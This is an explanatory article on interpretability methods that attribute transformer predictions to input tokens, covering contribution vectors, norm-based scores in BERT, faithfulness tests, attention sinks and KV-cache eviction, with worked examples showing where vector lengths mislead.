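# Explaining transformer decisions by the norms and sums of token vectors, and where this goes wrong

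## Token vectors, contributions and tests of an explanation

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the assistants ChatGPT and Claude are among them. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers repeatedly revises that vector, mixing in information from the other tokens. The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute its answer, which may be a label such as "positive review" or the next word of a text.

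Token attribution tries to explain a single prediction by its input. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes this as finding how much each input token contributed, with one score per input position. The scores are signed if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down. For the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and the label "positive", we hope for a high score on "superb" and, if the method is signed, a negative score on "drags".

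A transformer's internal vector for a token is a sum, and one family of methods groups the terms of that sum by the input token they came from. This gives one vector per input token, at every position and in every layer, but people want one number per token. There are several ways to turn the vectors into numbers. They rank the tokens differently, and each discards some information.

### One token through one layer

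BERT, a text encoder that Google published in 2018, is the usual test subject in this literature. Its base version has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each. On entry to a layer, the word at position $i$ has the vector $x_i$. An attention head compares $x_i$ with the vector $x_j$ at every position $j$, by a dot product between a linear transformation of $x_i$ (the query) and one of $x_j$ (the key). The softmax function turns the results into attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}$, which are positive and add up to 1. A third linear transformation gives each $x_j$ a value vector, and the head's output is the weighted sum of these value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote it with the head's output matrix folded in:

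$$\text{head}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The layer adds up the outputs of its heads. In a model that generates text from left to right, $j$ runs only over positions up to $i$.

Next comes the residual connection: the layer adds the attention output to the $x_i$ that came in, so the old vector survives inside the new one. Layer normalisation then brings the result to a standard scale. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, entry by entry:

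$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function $g$ to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Without biases, this is $\mathrm{FFN}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. A second residual connection and a second normalisation complete the layer.

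BERT uses that order. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, report that modern models normalise before each block, and that some, such as Llama 2, skip subtracting the mean. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a layer of this newer kind, with a gated feed-forward network in place of the plain one. All of these versions include the residual additions.

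After the last layer, the model converts one token's final vector into logits (raw scores), and softmax turns these into probabilities. BERT places an extra classification token at the front of every text and passes that token's final vector to a classification head, typically two small layers that return one logit per class. A generative model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix, which returns one logit for every token in its vocabulary.

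### The contribution vector

In a model that normalises before each block, a token's vector at any depth equals its input embedding plus everything that attention heads and feed-forward networks have added to it so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its terms belong to components of the model, though, and token attribution needs the same vector sorted by input token. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, state the goal as an identity. For a text of $N$ tokens,

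$$x_i=\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

Here $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the contribution vector of input token $k$: the part of the vector at position $i$ that the decomposition assigns to $k$. Before the first layer the split is trivial, since $x_{i\leftarrow i}=x_i$ and all other parts are zero. Attention makes it interesting. Write $W$ for $W^VW^O$, leave the bias aside, put the identity in for each $x_j$ and swap the order of the sums:

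$$\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,x_jW=\sum_k\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}W\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is token $k$'s part of the output. It combines what the vectors at every position $j$ already contained from $k$. For example, if the vector at "acting" received something from "superb" in layer one, attention to "acting" in layer two also brings in some of "superb".

Among the other steps, the residual connection is simple to split, because one adds the parts token by token. Layer normalisation is a linear map plus a shift if one treats $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the whole vector, as a constant, so each part is divided by the same $\sigma$. Bias terms do not come from any token. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, leave them as separate terms of the sum, while Modarressi and colleagues share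 them out among the tokens. The feed-forward network is hard to split. Suppose its activation function $g$ sets negative numbers to zero, and two tokens supply 3 and −2 to one entry. The network computes $g(1)=1$, but $g(3)+g(-2)=3$. The mathematics alone does not determine how to split that 1 between the tokens, so a method must adopt a convention or leave the network out.

In the attention step, the derivation also treats the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ as constants at the values they took for this input (frozen attention), even though they depend on the tokens. The contribution vectors therefore show where the content of a vector came from, but not why the model attended where it did.

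The identity allows a linear decision score to be split among the tokens, as an invented example shows. Suppose three tokens contribute A = (3, 3), B = (2, 0) and C = (−1.5, 0), which sum to (3.5, 3), and the model decides by the first coordinate minus the second. The total then scores 0.5. Because the rule is linear, it can also be applied to each contribution separately. A adds 0, B adds 2 and C adds −1.5, which sum to the same 0.5.

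### Two separate reductions

A ranking of tokens requires two choices. One is how to turn a contribution vector into a number. The main options are:

- the norm score, which is the vector's length, usually Euclidean;
- the coordinate sum, or the mean of the entries;
- the distance score, which rates a token by how near its vector lies to the total, or by how far the total moves without it;
- the prediction-based score, the signed amount that the vector adds to a logit.

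Methods also differ in how they combine many layers into one score. Rollout reduces each layer to a table of token-to-token numbers, then multiplies the tables. Vector propagation carries the contribution vectors through all the layers and reduces them to numbers only at the end. Other analyses stay within a single layer. Their "tokens" are the vectors entering that layer, and above the first layer each of these vectors already mixes information from many words.

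Published methods pair the options differently, as the table shows. GlobEnc is an earlier method that shares some authors with DecompX, and ALTI is by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà.

| Method | Vector to number | Layers to one score |
|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | norm | none, one layer at a time |
| GlobEnc | norm | rollout |
| ALTI | distance | rollout |
| DecompX | contribution to a logit | vector propagation |
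| DecompX without the classification head | norm | vector propagation |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Modarressi and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time. It is useful for keeping the two choices separate, because it shows that a norm can be taken after vector propagation as well as used in a rollout. When GlobEnc does badly in a test, the cause may therefore be the norm, the rollout, or the omission of the feed-forward network.

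### Faithfulness and how people test it

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a forecast of reoffending and an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will believe it.

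Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human approval cannot serve as the test of an explanation. Suppose a heat-map highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because they would distrust the model when they saw punctuation highlighted, but the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful in every case, and they call for faithfulness to be judged by degree, for each task and type of input.

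The usual tests erase tokens and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

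Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important tokens should make the model less confident. Sufficiency should be low, because those tokens alone should support nearly the same prediction. A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the supposedly important tokens made the model more confident. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on a single cut-off by erasing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and averaging the results. They call these averages AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve.

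Modarressi and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different quantity, the mean drop over $N$ test texts when the top $K$ per cent of tokens give way to BERT's mask token:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(K)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p(\hat y\mid x_i)-p(\hat y\mid \tilde x_i^{(K)})\Big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class predicted for the full text and $\tilde x_i^{(K)}$ is the masked text. This is in effect comprehensiveness with tokens masked instead of deleted. Masking is preferred because mask tokens appeared throughout BERT's training, although a text full of them is still an unusual input. Papers use different cut-offs and replacements, so their figures are not directly comparable.

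Accuracy under masking is cruder. It is the share of test texts that the model still labels correctly after masking:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(K)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(\tilde x_i^{(K)})=y_i\big]$$

with $y_i$ the correct label. When the top tokens go first, lower is better. This measure conflicts with one of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines, which is to keep human labels out of tests of faithfulness. If the model has misread a text and the explanation correctly finds the word that misled it, masking that word may repair the prediction. Accuracy then rises, and the explanation loses marks for being right.

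This example uses the earlier review with invented probabilities. The model predicts "positive", and two explanations each name two of the review's eight words, so $K$ is 25.

| What the model sees | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| the full review | 0.90 |
| "superb" and "acting" masked | 0.40 |
| only "superb" and "acting" | 0.85 |
| "superb" and "drags" masked | 0.70 |
| only "superb" and "drags" | 0.60 |

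The explanation that names "superb" and "acting" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The one that names "superb" and "drags" gets 0.20 and 0.30, which is worse on both measures, even though "drags" did affect the model's decision by counting against the label. A method that ignores signs can correctly rank such a word near the top and still score poorly, because masking the word raises the label's probability.

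Suppose the probability for a second positive review falls from 0.80 to 0.70 when we mask the top quarter of tokens ranked by the first method. That method's AOPC(25) over the two reviews is (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30. If both predicted labels were correct before masking, accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent, because only the first review's probability falls below 0.5.

These tests measure effects, whereas a contribution vector records part of a computation that has already happened. A component's contribution and its effect can differ. Chen and colleagues traced credit backwards through GPT-2 small, an early generative model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. Components in the first layer behaved like a constant, receiving high credit on every prompt, including control prompts without the task.

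### Why attention weights alone fell short

The simplest attribution method uses attention weights alone, without computing contribution vectors. Around 2019 several groups tested this, with mostly disappointing results. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) averaged about 0.4 on film-review sentences and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They also often found very different weights that left the prediction essentially unchanged. In one negative review, shifting the weights from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01.

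In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items in order of attention until the decision flipped. For ten of their sixteen models with context-mixing encoders, removing items in order of gradient flipped the decision with fewer removals on more than half of the test texts. Attention still did better than a random order, and they concluded that it is a noisy predictor of importance.

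DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Attention agreed best with the evidence people had marked, ahead of gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs. But attention scored only 0.129 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, though it still beat random scores, at 0.058. The three methods had similar sufficiency scores.

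The evidence against attention as an explanation was not conclusive. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", which found that the adversarial weights do not perform as reliably as the learned ones. Most of the evidence also came from recurrent networks with attention on top. Jain and Wallace saw much closer agreement, around 0.65 to 0.7 on film reviews, with a simple encoder that did not mix the words beforehand. That result gives little support to attention as an explanation in transformers, which mix words in every layer.

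Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, suggest that one cause is the pattern of weights, which can itself carry information to later parts of the model, so a weight on a comma may work as a signal. For transformers, Kobayashi and colleagues point to a simpler cause in the formula for a head. The head sums the products $\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)$, and the weight is only one factor in each product. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. BERT gives large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but earlier work had found that changing those weights barely affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the whole product instead of the weight alone.

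## Scoring a token by the length of its vector

The proposal rests on a small rearrangement of the attention formula. Programs usually compute a head in two stages: they average the value vectors $v(x_j)$ using the attention weights, then multiply the average by the output matrix $W^O$. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so Kobayashi and colleagues could move the matrix inside:

$$y_i=\Big(\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}\,v(x_j)\Big)W^O=\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}\,v(x_j)W^O=\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)$$

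Each term now belongs to one position $j$. The norm score of token $j$ is the Euclidean length of its term:

$$\|\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\|=\alpha_{i,j}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

Because the attention weight is positive, the norm of the weighted vector is the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$. Norm scores can therefore rank tokens differently from attention weights only if the vectors $f(x_j)$ differ in length. An attention weight doesn't reflect that length, and Kobayashi and colleagues find the same gap in methods that use the size of a gradient. If an output is a sum of terms $k\,a$, its derivative with respect to $a$ is $k$, whatever the size of $a$.

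Because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, token $j$'s contribution to the layer's attention output is $\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}f^h(x_j)$, where $h$ numbers the heads. One could measure the length of this sum, or measure each head's vector and add the lengths. The triangle inequality relates the two:

$$\Big\|\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}f^h(x_j)\Big\|\;\le\;\sum_h\big\|\alpha^h_{i,j}f^h(x_j)\big\|$$

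Adding the lengths of the heads' vectors gives the same score as adding the vectors and measuring the result only when all the vectors point the same way. Suppose one head contributes (3, 1) from a token and another contributes (−3, 1). Each vector has length 3.16, so the lengths add up to 6.32, but the vectors add up to (0, 2), which has length 2. If the heads contribute (2, 0) and (1, 0) from a second token, both methods give 3. The first token therefore scores higher than the second if we add lengths, but lower if we add vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues use the length of the sum for whole layers, which fits the computation better because the layer passes on only the sum.

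### What the lengths showed in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 sequences from Wikipedia, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. Within a head, the coefficient of variation of $\|f(x)\|$ (its standard deviation divided by its mean) averaged 0.22, so a typical length lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of the variation comes from the head's matrices, which stretch some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. The incoming vectors vary less in length, with a coefficient of 0.12, because the previous layer has just normalised them.

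A spread of 0.22 is modest beside attention weights, which can differ a hundredfold. Random variation of that size would seldom change which token comes first, but here vector length falls as attention weight rises. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for the separator token, so the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest vectors. It was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens, where weight and length are nearly unrelated. (An appendix to the paper describes these figures as correlations with the weighted norm $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, but the main text gives $\|f(x)\|$, which fits the argument.) Attention weights therefore mislead most about special tokens and punctuation.

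This pattern supports Clark and colleagues' 2019 suggestion that when the text contains nothing a head is suited to collect, BERT places the head's weight on the separator as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. The weight has to go somewhere because a head's weights must add up to 1. High weights alone could not confirm this suggestion, since a high weight on a long vector would have added a lot to the head's output. The norms showed that little content came from the separator.

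Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent in BERT's training text and averaged each token's attention weights and vector lengths over all 144 heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length and 0.06 with attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so among the remaining tokens the weights also favour rare words to some extent.

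These results show where a head's output comes from. The experiment involved neither erasing tokens nor explaining a prediction, so it does not show that norm scores faithfully explain what BERT predicts.

### A test against word alignments

The same paper also tested norm scores against word alignments made by people. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English, then paired each English word with the German word that had either the highest attention weight or the highest norm score. They measured how much the pairs disagreed with the human alignments using the alignment error rate, where lower is better.

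A translation model produces its output one word at a time, so its attention at each step can be interpreted in two ways. When the model has just received "a" and is about to produce "student", its attention may relate to "ein", the German source of "a", or to "Schüler", the source of "student". The paper calls these interpretations alignment with input and alignment with output. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

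| Alignment error rate | With output word | With input word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Norms, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Norms, layer with the highest average norm | 83.0 | 25.0 |

Norms beat weights in each direct comparison. The best layer scored 25.0 with norms (lower is better), compared with 28.4 for fast_align and 21.0 for GIZA++, two dedicated alignment programs. Norms did better for the same reason as in BERT, because the token that marks the end of the sentence received large weights but had short vectors. The advantage grew when Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the test with eight heads per layer instead of four. The best layers then scored 38.7 with weights and 26.3 with norms.

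The last row of the table gives the error of the layer with the longest vectors. If that layer were reliably the best, we could find the best layer without human alignments. It was the best in one setting, but in the other its error was 83.0, far worse than the average layer's. The heads showed the same reversal. Those with larger average norms had lower error when aligned with the input word (a rank correlation of −0.44) and higher error when aligned with the output word (0.56). Kobayashi and colleagues leave the reason open, but their layer-by-layer results suggest one. Early layers attended to the source of the word just received, and later layers to the source of the word about to come. A layer's average norm is the same in both settings, so the rule presumably picked the same early layer each time, which was the wrong layer for aligning the output word. A large norm indicates that a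 layer moved a lot of content, but not whether that content helps to align the input word or the output word.

Choosing a single head by its norm was also unreliable. With input words, four of the five training runs gave errors between 23.6 and 25.7, while the fifth gave 77.5.

The test measures agreement with people, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. A translation model might rely on a neighbouring word where an annotator would mark the dictionary equivalent. The result shows that norms remove a known source of noise from attention weights, but not that they show what the model used.

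### The residual connection and layer normalisation

The residual connection adds the old vector $x_i$ to the attention output, so the attention output is only part of what a layer passes on. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the norm score to cover this sum and the normalisation that follows.

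The residual connection needs no new mathematics, because $x_i$ simply joins token $i$'s own part. Normalisation takes one more step. Let $y=\sum_j y_j$ be the vector before normalisation, split by token. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each part can have its own mean subtracted. Standard deviations do not add up in this way, so every part is divided by the standard deviation of the whole:

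$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\sum_j g_y(y_j)+\beta,\qquad g_y(y_j)=\frac{y_j-\mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)}\odot\gamma$$

Kobayashi and colleagues call the split exact, and the parts do add up to the true output. But $\sigma(y)$ depends on all the tokens, so, like the attention weights, it is constant only for this particular input and would change if one token were missing.

The three vectors from the earlier example, A = (3, 3), B = (2, 0) and C = (−1.5, 0), show what this does to lengths. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0. The vectors sum to (3.5, 3), which has mean 3.25 and standard deviation 0.25.

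| Token | Vector | Length | After subtracting its mean | After dividing by 0.25 | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.24 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2.00 | (1, −1) | (4, −4) | 5.66 |
| C | (−1.5, 0) | 1.50 | (−0.75, 0.75) | (−3, 3) | 4.24 |

The new vectors add up to (1, −1), which is also what normalising the total gives. A falls from first place to last. The example exaggerates the effect because its vectors have only two coordinates, so subtracting the mean removes one of two directions, compared with one of 768 in BERT-base. But the learned scale $\gamma$ can also reorder tokens, because it stretches some coordinates and shrinks others. A norm score therefore depends on where in the layer one measures it.

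### The context-mixing ratio

With the whole attention block split by token, Kobayashi and colleagues could ask how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. They added up the parts from all other positions to get $\tilde x_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}$. The token's own part, $\tilde x_{i\leftarrow i}$, includes what it receives through the residual connection and through attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio compares the two lengths:

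$$r_i=\frac{\|\tilde x_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}\|}{\|\tilde x_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}\|+\|\tilde x_{i\leftarrow i}\|}$$

The table gives average ratios, as percentages, for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type. The third row follows a 2020 convention from Abnar and Zuidema, which assumes that attention and the residual connection matter equally.

| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
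|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Norms of the attention output | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, residual assumed equal | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Norms, with residual and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Other tokens contribute less than a fifth of a new vector when measured by norms over the whole block, but almost all of it when measured by attention weights. Most of the difference comes from the residual connection, which carries a much longer vector than the attention output. The result changed little when Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the measurement on 25 versions of BERT-base from different random starting points. The share from other tokens averaged 17.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.4. This share tended to be smaller per layer in larger models, falling from 37.3 per cent in the two-layer BERT-tiny to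 14.9 per cent in the 24-layer BERT-large.

Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why the attention output is so short. Heads place much of their weight on short vectors, such as the separator's, and the value and output matrices shrink vectors, by an estimated factor of 0.88 in BERT-base. The second reason is hard to generalise, though, because they also report that RoBERTa-base has an estimated factor of 1.30, which is an expansion, and yet a lower mixing ratio than BERT-base.

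The low ratio fits BERT's training. BERT learned to fill in masked words, but most tokens are not masked, and for those the model only has to reproduce the word it received. In the middle and later layers, the ratio for masked tokens rose to between 19 and 30 per cent, against 15 to 20 per cent overall. These figures all come from pre-trained models, so a model fine-tuned to classify texts may mix more, or at different points.

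The ratio describes one attention block, and BERT-base has twelve, so a ratio below a fifth also doesn't mean that BERT's final vectors are mostly about their own words. If each block kept 81.2 per cent of a word's own contribution and we multiplied the shares, about 8 per cent would remain at the end, though multiplying norms across layers has its own problems.

### Feed-forward blocks

The 2021 analysis left out the feed-forward network, which holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters. The network handles each position separately, but the vector it receives already contains parts from many tokens, and it can enlarge some of them and shrink others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) added the network to the norm score in *Feed-Forward Blocks Analyzing in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*, using integrated gradients. This technique moves the input from a baseline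 to its actual value and adds up the gradient along the way. The shares it assigns to the parts of the input add up to the output.

Take one entry of the vector just before the activation function $g$. Let $u_j$ be token $j$'s part of that entry, and let $s$ be the sum of all parts, including the bias. With a baseline of zero, token $j$'s share of $g(s)$ is

$$u_j\int_0^1 g'(ts)\,dt=u_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

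The right-hand side follows because $g$ depends only on the sum and $g(0)=0$. Kobayashi and colleagues compute the integral numerically, but the convention is easier to see in the closed form, where every token's part of an entry has the same multiplier. BERT's activation function, GELU, is $g(s)=s\,\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the multiplier is $\Phi(s)$, a number between 0 and 1.

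The earlier example had parts of 3 and −2 and an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. The sum is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so the shares are 3 and −2. Shapley values, which average a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could arrive, give 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to the correct output of 1, and the choice between them is a convention. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, on ten short texts with BERT-tiny and got similar overall results. Shapley values took more than 15 minutes to calculate for a text of 15 tokens, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

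The three extensions thus rest on different assumptions:

| Component | What the split requires |
|---|---|
| Attention | weights held at their values for this input |
| Residual connection | nothing further |
| Layer normalisation | the standard deviation of the whole vector held constant |
| Feed-forward network | a rule for sharing out a non-linear function, here integrated gradients from zero |

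Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each component changes the token-to-token norms by computing the table of norms before and after it and taking 1 minus the rank correlation between the two tables. Averaged over layers, feed-forward networks scored 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, and normalisation scored 0.27 and 0.38. The feed-forward networks often strengthened links between pieces of one word or parts of a set phrase, such as the link from "rather" to "than" in GPT-2's third layer.

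The next steps in the layer undid much of this change, so an analysis that stopped right after the feed-forward network would overstate it. In most layers, the residual connection added back a vector more than twice as long as the network's output, and the normalisation that followed shrank a few coordinates in which that output was unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 per cent of coordinates with the smallest normalisation scales, the network's measured effect fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost to zero in GPT-2, at 0.02. A few very large coordinates can dominate norm scores in general, because Euclidean length squares each coordinate.

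Kobayashi and colleagues tested only small models, including versions of GPT-2 and OPT with around 120 million parameters. They expect their method to require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator was an early example of an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention despite having little meaning. Attention sinks are common, and the sink is often the first token in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, illustrates them with BERT's separator, which receives high attention but has small value vectors, and the product of the two is small. The survey also describes a proposed feedback loop in which high attention shrinks a sink's value vector, and the smaller vector leads to still more attention.

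*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one in the same head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 across the models tested. The paper summarises this as 3 to 10 times smaller, although a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times smaller. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero, measured performance, and concluded that this vector carries no useful content in heads with strong sinks. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation between attention weights and vector lengths because it measures the effect of changing the model's computation.

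Some sinks do have values of normal length. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with values near zero, which let a head do nothing, from sinks with values as long as those of ordinary tokens, which broadcast shared information to many positions. Its evidence for this difference includes small models trained on artificial tasks. The two kinds of sink have similar attention weights but different norm scores. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and argues that only sinks with large value vectors strongly affect the model's internal vectors.

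### Deciding which tokens to keep in memory

Norm scores also have an engineering use. A model that generates text stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and eviction methods save memory by deleting the entries that seem least important. Many of these methods measure importance by the total attention an entry has received.

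*Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) multiplied the attention score by the length of the value vector, measured as the sum of absolute coordinates (the L1 norm) instead of the Euclidean length. In tests with two 7-billion-parameter models on 16 long-text tasks, this beat attention-only scores on a wide range of them. Later papers built on the idea. *AhaKV* (2025) uses squared Euclidean lengths, smoothed over neighbouring tokens because the raw values vary too much. *SelKV* (2026) uses a contribution score to choose tokens separately in each head, and *DepthKV* (2026) defines its importance score both with and without value lengths. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) applies value information to models that write long chains of reasoning. These methods generally measure the cached value vector before the output matrix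 is applied, so their scores are related to $\|\alpha f(x)\|$ but not equal to it.

Including value lengths does not always help. *KVCompose* (2025) added them to its scoring method and concluded that attention alone was reliable enough, even though it found that the lengths varied by a factor of up to about 100.

The norm score can also underestimate the effect of evicting a token. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) points out that removing a token differs from setting its value to zero, because removal also redistributes its attention to the other tokens. Suppose a sink has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero. Its norm score is 0, and zeroing its value changes nothing. But deleting it increases the remaining weights from a total of 0.1 to 1, which makes the head's output ten times as long.

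*MomentKV* (2026) gives a formula that covers this case. Let $w$ be the share of attention on the deleted tokens, $\bar v_{\text{del}}$ their attention-weighted average value and $\bar v_{\text{keep}}$ that of the tokens that stay. The full output minus the output after deletion is

$$w\,(\bar v_{\text{del}}-\bar v_{\text{keep}})$$

For the sink, this is $-0.9\,\bar v_{\text{keep}}$, a large error even though the sink's norm score is 0. Conversely, a token with a long value vector can be safe to delete if that vector is close to the average of the rest. The error depends on the vectors' directions as well as their lengths.

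## What a length leaves out

A vector's length does not determine what it adds to a decision. In the earlier three-token example, the decision score is the dot product with the weight vector $w=(1,-1)$, so the total, (3.5, 3), scores 0.5.

| Token | Contribution vector | Norm score | Added to the decision | Decision score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2 | −1.5 |
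| C | (−1.5, 0) | 1.50 | −1.5 | 2 |

The norm score ranks A first, but removing A's vector leaves the decision score at 0.5. Removing B's vector reverses the decision. C counts against the outcome, which its norm score of 1.50 does not show. An erasure test that followed the norm ranking would mask A first. If masking a token only removed its vector, the test would record no change.

### Sign and direction

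A vector and its opposite have the same length. If C were (1.5, 0), it would support the decision instead of opposing it, and its norm score would still be 1.50.

With more than one class, a token's contribution has no single sign, because its effect depends on which classes are compared. Suppose the two coordinates are the logits of two classes. A then adds 3 to each, which doesn't help the model choose between them but would count heavily against a third class whose logit stayed at 0. A norm score gives A the same importance in both comparisons. Modarressi and colleagues criticise earlier vector-based methods for producing scores that measure absolute importance without showing which label a token favours.

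Sign is part of a more general loss. The contribution to a linear decision is

$$w\cdot v=\|w\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The norm score keeps $\|v\|$ and drops $\cos\theta$, which is 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.71 for C. A vector as long as A could add anything from −6 to 6, depending on where it points.

The angle matters even more in BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. A randomly chosen direction has a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, with any fixed weight vector, so nearly all of a random vector's length lies in directions that don't affect the decision. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows in simulations that cosines between normally distributed vectors cluster more tightly around zero as the number of dimensions grows. It also finds much higher cosines between the vectors of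 real transformers, so random directions are only a rough guide to them.

### Cancellation between tokens

Adding two more tokens to the example, D = (0, 5) and E = (0, −5), leaves the total at (3.5, 3) and the decision score at 0.5, because the two vectors sum to zero. But D and E each have length 5, so they tie for first in the norm ranking, above A.

Calling D and E important is defensible, since removing either one alone would move the decision score by 5. But their signed contributions, −5 and 5, show that they offset each other, and their lengths don't. The five signed contributions also add up to the total vector's score, 0.5, whereas the five lengths add up to 17.74, far more than the total vector's length of 4.61.

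Norm scores also depend on how the text is split into tokens, because the length of a sum of vectors can differ from the sum of their lengths. Suppose a rare word enters the model as two tokens that contribute (6, 0) and (−4, 0). Together they contribute (2, 0), which has length 2, but their separate norm scores add up to 10.

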